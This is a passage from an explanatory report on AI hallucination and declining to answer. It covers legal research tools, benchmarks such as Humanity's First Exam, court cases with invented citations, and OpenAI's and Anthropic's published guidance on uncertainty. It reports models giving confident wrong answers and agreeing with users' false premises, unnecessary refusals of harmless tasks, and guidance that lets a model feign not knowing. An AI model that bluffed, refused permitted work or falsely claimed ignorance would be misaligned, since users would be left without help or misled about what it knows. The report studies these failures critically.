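The vendors relied on retrieval-augmented generation. The tool searches its database for material related to the question and passes the most relevant passages to a language model along with the question. The model writes an answer based on the passages, and the tool adds citations. LexisNexis (2024) described further steps that favor recent and authoritative documents and confirm that the cited cases are real. If the search finds nothing relevant, the tool should decline to answer.

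A search usually finds something, however, even when no relevant document exists. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It named a real case decided by another judge, probably because the case involved a man called William Luther. The tool should have declined to answer or explained that it could find no such judge.

The search can also return sources on the wrong subject. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term with a similar name.

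A document on the right subject may still contain outdated law. For example, Lexis+ AI gave an outdated standard for judging abortion restrictions. It cited a real case that no court had overturned, but it took the standard from that case's description of an older ruling, which the Supreme Court had since overruled.

The model can also misread a suitable passage. Westlaw's assistant reported that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. In the cited passage, the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant, which owned the game.

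Westlaw's assistant sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote the text first and then removed citations to cases marked as bad law. If so, this safeguard removed the citations that could have alerted a lawyer to the error.

The table shows how often each cause contributed to the hallucinated answers in their study. An answer could have several causes.

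| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error in reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI most. Westlaw's assistant more often had useful documents and drew the wrong conclusion from them.

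### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested these three tools between March and May 2024. Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI both belong to Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis's main rival. The team registered its 202 questions before the evaluation so that it could not pick questions the tools had got wrong.

Eighty of the questions were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams, and 70 had answers that depended on the place or date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 contained a false premise. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach solar panels.

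The researchers graded the responses by hand. They called a response accurate if it was correct and cited relevant sources, even if it answered only part of the question. A response was hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. It was incomplete if the tool refused to answer, gave irrelevant information or made correct claims without citations. Another grader independently graded 48 responses and agreed with the original grades 85% of the time.

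The last column of the table leaves out incomplete responses.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions when it answered without a legal database. Retrieval therefore reduced errors, but none of the legal research tools came close to eliminating them.

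Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on as few questions as Lexis+ AI only because it left so many without a complete answer. Almost half of the complete answers it gave were wrong or cited an unsuitable source. The tool searched only practical guides written by Thomson Reuters' lawyers, not cases and statutes, so it refused mostly when the guides didn't cover a question. Its refusals did little to filter out answers that were likely to be wrong.

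If incomplete responses count as declines and each error loses 1 point, Lexis+ AI scores 48 points per 100 questions, Westlaw 9 and Ask Practical Law AI 3. If each error loses 3 points, Lexis+ AI still scores 14, but the other two tools, both from Thomson Reuters, fall far below zero. The comparison is rough because some incomplete responses are correct answers without citations, which are more useful than refusals.

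Westlaw's result is partly due to its longer answers. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, and a single false statement made the whole answer count as hallucinated.

The tools did best on the questions with false premises, where the researchers also accepted a refusal as correct if the tool reported finding no relevant sources. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw often corrected the false premise, while Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer most of these questions.

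### The dispute over which product was tested

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI and did not include Westlaw's assistant. Critics considered the comparison unfair because Thomson Reuters did not intend Ask Practical Law AI for researching cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI had accepted the false premise that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented from the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that when one critic, a law firm's head of knowledge services, put the same question to Westlaw's assistant, it correctly answered that she had not dissented.

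The researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company then granted access, and its results were worse in the new test. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the Westlaw assistant hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

Mike Dahn, who headed Westlaw's product management, responded on behalf of Thomson Reuters that the assistant was about 90% accurate in internal tests based on how customers used it. He suggested that the study included types of questions customers rarely asked. LexisNexis objected that the researchers defined hallucination too broadly and had tested Lexis+ AI before an update in late April 2024.

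Magesh and colleagues agree that they made the questions difficult on purpose and that their rates do not estimate errors in everyday use. They wanted to test the vendors' claim that retrieval had solved the problem. Westlaw's assistant could be 90% accurate on common questions and 42% accurate on theirs. But Dahn's reply gave no questions or grades that outsiders could check, and 90% accuracy still falls far short of a promise to avoid hallucinations.

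The study did not test CoCounsel, so it doesn't directly refute Casetext's claim. But Thomson Reuters had bought Casetext and confirmed that Westlaw's assistant drew on Casetext's technology, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024).

Vendors have since become more careful about their claims. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* compares archived web pages with later ones. LexisNexis replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" in the title of Wellen's article and removed the opening paragraph that repeated the claim. In later marketing for CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters promised to reduce hallucinations and told lawyers to verify everything. Harvey, a newer company, published its own hallucination rate in 2024.

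### Tests since 2025

The Stanford figures describe products from early 2024, and LLRX's review of marketing claims argues that nobody should use them to judge the much better tools of 2026. Newer independent evidence is limited, partly because the largest vendors have stayed out of the tests.

Vals AI (2025), a company that evaluates AI models, compared three legal research products and ChatGPT with lawyers in October 2025. All four products beat the lawyers on accuracy, the authority of their sources and the suitability of their answers. They scored within four points of one another, so the specialized products had only a small advantage over ChatGPT. Lawyers did better on four of the ten question types, by an average of nine percentage points, according to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025).

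LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters chose not to take part, and vLex, another large vendor, withdrew before publication (Legal Tech Monitor, *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, 2025). The results therefore don't show how much the tools in the Stanford study have improved.

General models also do well on legal reasoning. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 88.6%, in Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*. But most LegalBench tasks supply the text to analyze, so they don't test whether a model can find the right case or recognize that there isn't one.

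Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark uses a much stricter standard, giving a model credit only if it completes the whole task. Leading models completed fewer than 10% of its more than 1,200 tasks, which resemble work at a law firm, in May 2026, according to *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026). The benchmark has about 75,000 grading criteria, or roughly 60 per task. A model with a 96% chance of meeting each one independently would complete only about 9% of such tasks. Most of the work could therefore have been correct, though the result suggests that a lawyer would have had to correct nearly every document.

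Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose a test closer to the promise about answers, which checks whether each important claim has a source that exists, applies in the relevant jurisdiction, is still current and supports the claim. Where no such source exists, a system could narrow its answer, ask for details or decline. Thomson Reuters (2026) now similarly warns that an AI system can cite a real authority that does not support its claim, and that simple benchmark scores can hide this.

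Another approach is to have AI check the citations in finished text. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested models on 390 legal excerpts. Every model caught more faulty citations when it could take up to 30 steps to investigate them than when it judged the text in one pass, and GPT-5 did best.

### Invented citations in court

Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. One court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 after they submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations. In Britain, the count in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October.

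More people now use AI tools, and judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented cases, so these counts don't show that the tools are becoming less accurate. The counts also miss real cases cited for points they don't support, unless someone reads the cited ruling.

People without legal training who represent themselves make many of the errors, but professionals make them too. According to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a senior British prosecutor cited an imaginary case that apparently came from an AI answer in an internet search. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

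Some lawyers trusted a safeguard that was weaker than they thought or did not exist. According to LLRX's review of marketing claims, one American lawyer defended a faulty filing by quoting LexisNexis's promise of hallucination-free citations, and a court fined the lawyer $3,500. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm who believed that an AI tool was connected to Westlaw and checked its own citations. It wasn't, and nonexistent authorities appeared in eight filings.

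### Who pays for a false answer

Courts have mostly held lawyers responsible for what they file, whichever tool they used. A company can also be liable for false statements that its AI makes to the public. Magesh and colleagues mention a Canadian airline that was held responsible for wrong information from its chatbot.

A Munich court went further and held Google liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries shown above its search results, in a ruling that news outlets reported in June 2026. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google could not rely on the protection that applies to ordinary search results.

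Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). If the ruling stands, linking to real sources will not protect a company whose summary misrepresents them. The ruling would also give companies a financial reason to decline to answer when the sources are unclear, at least for damaging claims about people and businesses. A wrong answer about a tax deadline or a drug dose raises legal questions that the Munich case did not involve.

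## Google DeepMind's test of easy questions and the claim of predictability

If a legal research tool were right whenever it answered, a lawyer could act on every answer without knowing which legal questions are hard for the tool. Declining is supposed to make an assistant predictable in this way. Users of today's assistants have to learn from experience which tasks are safe to give them, and a correct answer to one question may be little evidence that the next will be correct.

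The claim concerns only whether the answers given are right. People also call a system predictable if it gives the same response each time, or if it fails only on questions they expect to be hard. A system can have one of these properties without the others. A tax program with an outdated rate gives the same wrong answer every time. A system that releases only machine-checked proofs doesn't release faulty ones, but its search may find a proof on one run and time out on the next.

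### Models that declined less and erred more

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared older and newer models from several families, including OpenAI's GPT. The older models often avoided questions. The newer ones, which were larger and had more training in following instructions, avoided fewer questions but gave plausible wrong answers much more often. People who checked the answers frequently overlooked errors on hard questions.

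Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too, but the newer models made errors at every level of difficulty. Users therefore couldn't avoid wrong answers by asking only easy questions. The newer models were less sensitive to how a question was phrased, although some variation remained at every level of difficulty.

Some later models decline far more often, as Gemini 4 Carbon does on the hard questions in AA-Omniscience. That benchmark doesn't show whether models have stopped giving wrong answers to easy questions.

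### How Humanity's First Exam works

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other parts of Google tested 18 recent models on tasks that most people can do in a minute or two. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them.

The team began with leading models' mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new prompts of the same kinds. They kept a prompt only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in four attempts. Four people then tried each prompt without tools, and the team kept only those that at least three solved. A final audit removed 115 of the remaining 251 groups of prompts because of problems such as ambiguous pictures and wrong reference answers.

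This left 136 families of four prompts, or 544 prompts in total, 316 of which include an image. In one family, each prompt shows words in colored letters. One prompt asks for the color of the second letter of every word, another for the color of the third, and another for the colors of the vowels. The prompts in a family are similar questions that may have different answers, not four wordings of one question.

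Each model answered each prompt six times. The main measure, which Kelly and colleagues call "family pass^4", starts with the chance that four of those six responses, picked at random, are all right. If five of the six are right (83%), only five of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong response, so the chance is 33%. Multiplying the chances for the four prompts in a family gives the chance that all 16 picked responses are right.

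A companion measure, "family pass@4", is the chance that at least one of the 16 is right. The table gives both measures for five of the models, averaged over all families. The last two columns are predictions that assume two kinds of independence between errors.

| Model | Single response right | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right | All 16 right if every error were independent | All 16 right if only errors on different prompts were independent |
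|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% | 70% | 90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% | 65% | 84% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% | 49% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% | 34% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% | 0.2% | 8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result of the 18 models, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the worst. Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, came ninth.

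Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, since they solve nearly every family at least once. This is weak support, because a model gets credit for a family if it answers any one of the four prompts correctly. A model that always solved three prompts in each family and always failed the fourth would score 100% on this measure and zero on the main one.

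GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were mostly of this kind. Its published scores imply that it got 11 prompts wrong on all six attempts, which account for 66 of its 73 wrong answers. Its results were consistent on almost every prompt. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the main measure came from prompts that a model always failed, and the other half came from prompts on which its results varied.

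### What one mistake says about the next

If every response had the same chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, Gemini 4 Carbon would get all 16 responses right in 49% of families (0.956^16). It actually did so in 80.5%, which means its errors cluster, mostly on individual prompts. If the four prompts are independent but repeated attempts at the same prompt can fail together, the expected score is 77%, close to the actual score.

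For the 12 best models, the actual score was only 1.9 to 7.8 percentage points above this second prediction. A model that fails one prompt is therefore only slightly more likely than usual to fail a similar one. In 61% to 85% of the families where one of these models made any mistake, it erred on just one prompt and answered the other three correctly on every attempt.

This makes it hard to learn from experience where a model is safe. A model that has read the colors of a sign correctly three times, with slightly different instructions each time, may still get them wrong when the instructions change again. Testing the exact question a business will ask is more useful, because a model's results on one prompt tend to repeat.

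Different models often fail on the same prompt, too. In one family of four spatial reasoning prompts, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. That prompt accounted for 78 wrong responses, while the other three together accounted for 11. A second model from a different developer is therefore a less independent check than it might seem.

### Mistakes where people don't expect them

Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to label the cause of each failure, and 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image. The most common problems were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). When the team repeated the labeling with Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of image errors was 72%.

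The top nine models got all 16 responses right in 83% to 97% of the text-only families, compared with 64% to 89% of those with images. No model had a perfect score in any of the exam's four broad categories. The best result was GPT-6.2 Astra's 98.3% in mathematics and rule-following.

Extra reasoning helped much more with text than with images. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort setting from low to high increased its score in mathematics and rule-following from 55.1% to 97.5%, but increased its score on the vision tasks only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

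People were most accurate on the vision prompts and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following, the reverse of the models' order. Across 19 narrower kinds of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Logical deduction was the hardest for people, but the models almost always solved it. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for models.

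Prompts that all four people solved were no easier for the models than prompts that only three solved. At least one model failed at least once on 60 of the 86 prompts with unanimous human answers. How easy a question seems to a user is therefore a poor predictor of whether these models will fail on it.

The team looked for tasks that seem trivial and that models get wrong, which exaggerates the difference between what people and models find difficult. The exam therefore cannot show how human and machine difficulty relate across ordinary questions, where Zhou and colleagues found broad agreement, and its error rates don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the team had finished writing the prompts, so most of the failures are not the ones the team used to select prompts.

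People answered the first prompt of each of the final families correctly 90.8% of the time. This was slightly below the single-response accuracy of the 12 best models, though the models' mistakes are harder to anticipate than people's. Nobody tested people on 16 responses per family, but they would probably have made mistakes there too.

### A decline scores the same as a mistake

Humanity's First Exam gives credit only if a response's final answer matches the reference. A model that said it couldn't count the mugs reliably would score zero, just as it would for a wrong number, so the error penalty is zero. If GPT-6.2 Astra had openly declined the 11 prompts it always got wrong, its score would not have changed, but a user would have been much better off.

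The models were also given only the prompt, with no invitation to decline. About 4% of the wrong responses gave no definite answer. The models therefore rarely declined unprompted when they were failing, but this result doesn't show how they would behave under a stated penalty.

The exam's "refusals" are responses that the provider's safety system blocked, and they make up 3% of all failures. Only Anthropic's models had any. Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0% on the main measure if the exam had counted its refusals and other non-answers as correct. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the tasks are harmless and a model should not refuse them.

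That is reasonable for a test of whether a model can do a simple job every time. Testing the predictability claim would require reporting wrong answers and declines separately, and counting how often every answer the model gave in a family was right.

### Answers that change from day to day

Running the same prompt six times shows how much a model's answers vary when nothing else changes. Outside a test, the information available to an assistant changes too. Starting in February 2026, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about false claims just before publishing articles on them, then asked again afterward. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the error rate can't be calculated.

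Some changes made the answers more useful, even though they made the assistants less consistent. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window as real on the first day, and all three corrected this on the second, after the fact check appeared.

Some answers were still wrong when Full Fact asked again. Grok first invented a quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, then dropped the quotation but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor. Two Gemini models continued to describe a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real.

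OpenAI and Google objected that the charity had used developer access, which differs from the products most people use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and said its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI also noted that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the pictures and videos. These are fair objections to using the trial to measure the consumer products, but they matter less for the narrower finding that a later answer can fix one error and add another.

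Full Fact has since started a more systematic test. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving "materially the same answer" over time and when the question is worded differently. For the first results, published in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity's team put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks and graded the repeated responses to 22 of the questions by hand.

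Many of the answers were accurate and reliable. In a handful of cases, models were clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Several models also presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some gave outdated information as current. A model could repeat these errors every day, so consistent answers are not necessarily correct.

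### Whether declines are stable

A decline protects a user only if the model declines again when the user repeats the question. A model's overall decline rate doesn't show whether it will, because a model that declines 20 of 100 questions on Monday and 20 on Tuesday may have declined the same 20 both times or 40 different ones. The Open Data Institute (ODI) measured how often 11 models declined questions in a British test set called CitizenQuery-UK, and reported that the models were inconsistent and hard to rely on. That finding concerns their general performance, not whether each model declined the same questions on every attempt.

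The safety refusals in Humanity's First Exam show that a model that declines a prompt once does not always decline it. Claude Haiku 5.5's published refusal rate works out to four refusals in 3,264 responses, spread over two families. Since the model had six attempts at each prompt, it cannot have refused any prompt every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had nine refusals in a single family, and since nine is not a multiple of six, it must have refused at least one prompt on some attempts but not others. These numbers are tiny, and a safety filter works differently from a judgment about knowledge, so they support no broader conclusion.

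A simpler reason that declines for lack of knowledge can vary is that some confidence scores come from random samples. The system that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested compares its original answer with ten more. Suppose a similar system answers only if at least seven match. Its chance of answering then depends on how often a new sample matches the original.

| Chance that each sample matches | Chance that the system answers |
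|---|---|
| 90% | 99% |
| 70% | 65% |
| 40% | 5% |

Near the threshold, the system would decline the same question about one time in three. Even well below the threshold, a user can get an answer by asking repeatedly. If the original answer is wrong and each sample has a 40% chance of matching it, a user who asks ten times has about a 43% chance of getting that wrong answer at least once. A developer can prevent this by storing the first decision, but a reworded question would usually count as new.

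Rewording that changes the instructions directly affects how often a model declines. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, it almost stopped declining. An ordinary paraphrase is a much smaller change, so this result doesn't show how often a model would decline one polite version of a question and answer another.

### What declining could repair

If GPT-6.2 Astra could recognize its own errors on Humanity's First Exam, it would need to decline only 2.2% of the time to give no wrong answers. Users would then not need to know that it struggles with certain pictures. The only difficulty is recognizing the errors, since declining so rarely would barely reduce coverage.

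Declining every prompt with an image would reduce coverage to 42% and still leave the mistakes on text prompts. The developer also cannot rely on telling the model to decline prompts that resemble its past failures, because failure on one prompt predicts little about whether the model will fail on others in the same family.

Kalai and colleagues' check, which declines if two answers disagree, would help some models much more than others. GPT-6.2 Sol is almost as accurate as GPT-6.2 Astra, but at least 41 of Sol's 89 wrong answers came on prompts that it got right on other attempts, so two attempts at those prompts will often disagree. If a model gets a prompt right five times in six, both answers are right 69% of the time, they disagree 28% of the time, and both are wrong about 3% of the time. On such prompts, the check would raise accuracy on answered questions from 83% to at least 96%,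 but in half of the disagreements it would decline when the original answer was right.

The same check could catch most of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors only if the model gave different wrong answers to the same prompt. If it miscounts the mugs the same way each time, the two answers match and the mistake goes undetected, so greater consistency would make the error harder to detect.

Expressions of doubt are another possible signal. Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives on 39% of the prompts they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Declining whenever a model hedged would therefore miss most failures from all three companies' models. It might also discard many correct answers, but Kelly and colleagues did not measure how often the models hedged when they were right.

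In 8% of the wrong responses, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version it was given, or accepted a false premise. Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that familiar names can suppress a model's tendency to decline. Altered puzzles also look familiar, so they may have the same effect, although nobody has traced it in these models. If so, a model would be least likely to decline on the questions where a user sees no reason to check the answer.

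## What assistants are told to do when unsure, and how users respond

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are published documents that describe how the companies want their models to behave, including when a model doesn't know an answer. Both companies want their models to be open about uncertainty, but neither requires a model to always either answer correctly or decline to answer.

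### How OpenAI ranks answers, hedges and declines

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A hedged answer signals doubt, for example with "I think" or "it might be".

OpenAI's ranking contains no numbers, so it doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8 and no answer 0. The table shows the best choice at each probability of being right, under two sets of penalties for wrong answers that both fit the ranking.

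| Loss from a hedged wrong answer | Loss from a confident wrong answer | Decline | Hedge | Answer confidently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | below 20% | 20% to 80% | above 80% |
| 4 | 9 | below 83% | 83% to 96% | above 96% |

A model with a 70% chance of being right should hedge in the first case and decline in the second. OpenAI gives a rule of thumb instead of a threshold, saying that the model should mention its uncertainty when doing so would or should change what the user does, and take more care when a mistake could cause serious harm. The model therefore has to judge the stakes itself, which it wouldn't need to do if the penalty for a wrong answer were stated.

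Elsewhere in the same version, OpenAI wants the model to ensure that all its factual claims are correct. This is not a strict guarantee, because when the model isn't confident enough, it can look for more information, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. The advice on expressing uncertainty is also a "guideline", the weakest kind of rule in the Spec, which users and developers can override even by implication.

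OpenAI's worked examples show that it wants a model to make an effort before giving up. For a hard competition maths problem, replying only that the question is too hard counts as a violation, and so does giving a confident wrong solution. OpenAI has only minor objections if the model describes two failed attempts and offers to continue, or if it gives a wrong solution but points out the doubtful assumption in it.

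Two other examples concern MD5 hashes, which are codes that a program computes from text. The hash of "hello" appears in many programming tutorials, so OpenAI wants the model to give it and considers adding "if I remember correctly" a minor flaw. When asked for the hash of "gremlin", the model should say it isn't sure and recommend a program that computes hashes.

### Changes in 2026

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since then. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

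The October 29, 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is organized around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists honesty and transparency among them, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the structure changed because models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

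Press reports on the new version don't mention the ranking of outcomes. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. The advice on unclear requests is also much like the earlier version's. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when a mistake would have serious consequences. For example, an assistant that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed.

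These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, not what the models reliably do. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the Spec as a target, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) introduces tests that measure how closely OpenAI's models follow it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models still fall short of the October 2026 version. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Those rules cover many kinds of behavior, so the figure doesn't show how often models break the rules on uncertainty.

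### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published its constitution for the Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should admit uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude would break this rule by bluffing, or by hedging on something it knows well.

Anthropic also says Claude may openly decline to answer but should generally avoid being vague on purpose. It adds that an unhelpful response is never automatically the safe choice, which is a reason for Claude not to decline every time it has any doubt. Anthropic sets no threshold and, unlike OpenAI, doesn't rank outcomes.

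Mowshowitz says OpenAI relies on rules of action while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue, and he thinks the October 2026 update widened the difference. OpenAI's detailed examples make it easier for an outsider to check whether a response follows the rules. But neither company's document sets a maximum error rate, so a developer who needs one below 5% will have to test the model on held-out questions.

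### What a decline reveals about a system's knowledge

Supporters of declining argue that it makes an assistant more transparent. When the assistant says "I don't know", users learn where its knowledge ends and know to look elsewhere. But if someone asks when a medicine was withdrawn and the assistant gives a vague answer like "some years ago", the user can't tell whether it lacked the date or was just being brief.

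Some of OpenAI's advice in the October 2025 version reduces errors but also reduces this kind of transparency. OpenAI tells the model to leave out nonessential details it is unsure of. The response is then less likely to be wrong, but the user doesn't learn that anything is missing. The same problem arises when a system replaces doubtful claims with vaguer ones.

A model can show that it is uncertain by giving an approximate number. If a user asks how many species of large animals died out in the last ice age, a model that follows OpenAI's advice might reply that estimates suggest over 100, instead of giving an exact figure such as 127. The user can tell from the word "estimates" that the number is uncertain, but not whether the uncertainty comes from the science or from the model's memory.

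A system's declines show the limits of its knowledge only if it usually lacks the answer when it declines and is usually right when it answers. In OpenAI's experiment with short factual questions, GPT-5-mini met only the first condition, so the fact that it answered a question was poor evidence that it had the right answer.

"I don't know" can also be untrue. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI lets a model pretend not to know something in a few situations. In one example, a company has told its chatbot to hide that it is based on GPT-4, and OpenAI accepts "I'm not sure" as a reply when a user asks. In another, a user describes the steps for making a chemical weapon without naming it and asks whether the steps have any known use. The model should reply that it isn't aware of any.

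OpenAI's reason is that if a model refused only when a user correctly guessed part of its confidential instructions, the user could reconstruct them by guessing one word at a time. OpenAI expects such questions to be extremely rare in normal use. Still, a user of Fred can't treat every "I'm not sure" as an honest report of what the system knows. Anthropic has a stricter rule for a similar case. Claude may decline to say which model a product uses, but it shouldn't deny being Claude.

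### Experiments on how people respond

Declining protects people only if they make good decisions afterward. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from wildlife cameras. Their system classified a photo when its prediction was likely to be reliable and otherwise passed the photo to a person. The researchers varied whether they told people that the system had declined and whether they showed them its prediction.

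People were significantly more accurate when they knew that the system had declined but did not see its prediction. This is probably because the system declined the photos on which its predictions were least reliable, so seeing a prediction could mislead people. The result favors declining outright over giving a hedged guess, at least when people can judge the evidence for themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together usually has no such evidence to examine.

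*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. Its responses expressed no doubt, doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...").

The first-person wording made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. Further analysis suggested that accuracy improved because people followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still followed some. The impersonal wording had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. OpenAI's sample phrases for a doubtful answer include both "I think" and the impersonal "It might be", and these results suggest that the choice between them could matter.

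The experiment compared hedged answers with confident ones but not with plain declines, so it can't show whether hedging or declining protects people better. It does show that a hedge can reduce the harm from a wrong answer. If people ignored hedges completely, a hedged wrong answer would do as much damage as a confident one. Hedging would then serve no purpose, and the middle range in the table of losses above would disappear.

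*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the rest of the response also affects trust. Participants judged how likely a model's answers were to be right. They overestimated its accuracy when they read its normal explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's confidence, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. One "I think" at the start of a long, confident explanation may therefore do little to stop readers from overestimating the answer's accuracy.

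### When a doubtful answer is better than none

Scoring a decline as zero assumes that a user who gets no answer can stop or look elsewhere, but some users have to act anyway. Suppose a traveler must immediately board one of two trains and has no idea which is right. The traveler's guess has a 50% chance of being right, and the assistant's answer has a 65% chance.

Let p be the assistant's chance of being right, q the user's own chance, and L the loss from a mistake. The assistant's answer is better for the user when

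p − (1 − p)L > q − (1 − q)L,

which simplifies to p > q. The size of the penalty makes no difference, because the user risks the same loss either way. An assistant that declined below 90% confidence would leave this traveler worse off, however serious it was to board the wrong train.

The same formula supports declining when people judge better than the system does. People may often do so on the questions a system declines, since those are the hardest for it. An assistant seldom has evidence of how well a user could do alone, but the user can tell it that they have to choose now and want its best guess.

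Needless declines are another problem. In Şenol's test of eleven models, about two-thirds of the declines were unnecessary. They matter most for people who have no doctor, lawyer or library to turn to, and are only an inconvenience for someone who can find the answer in a minute.

Companies also face commercial pressure to make their assistants decline less often. In March 2026, OpenAI said it had updated GPT-5.3 Instant, a ChatGPT model, to reduce "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats in response to user feedback. This suggests that some users found the earlier responses frustrating. It doesn't show that they prefer a wrong answer to a decline, because users can't easily tell which caveats were unnecessary until they know the correct answer.

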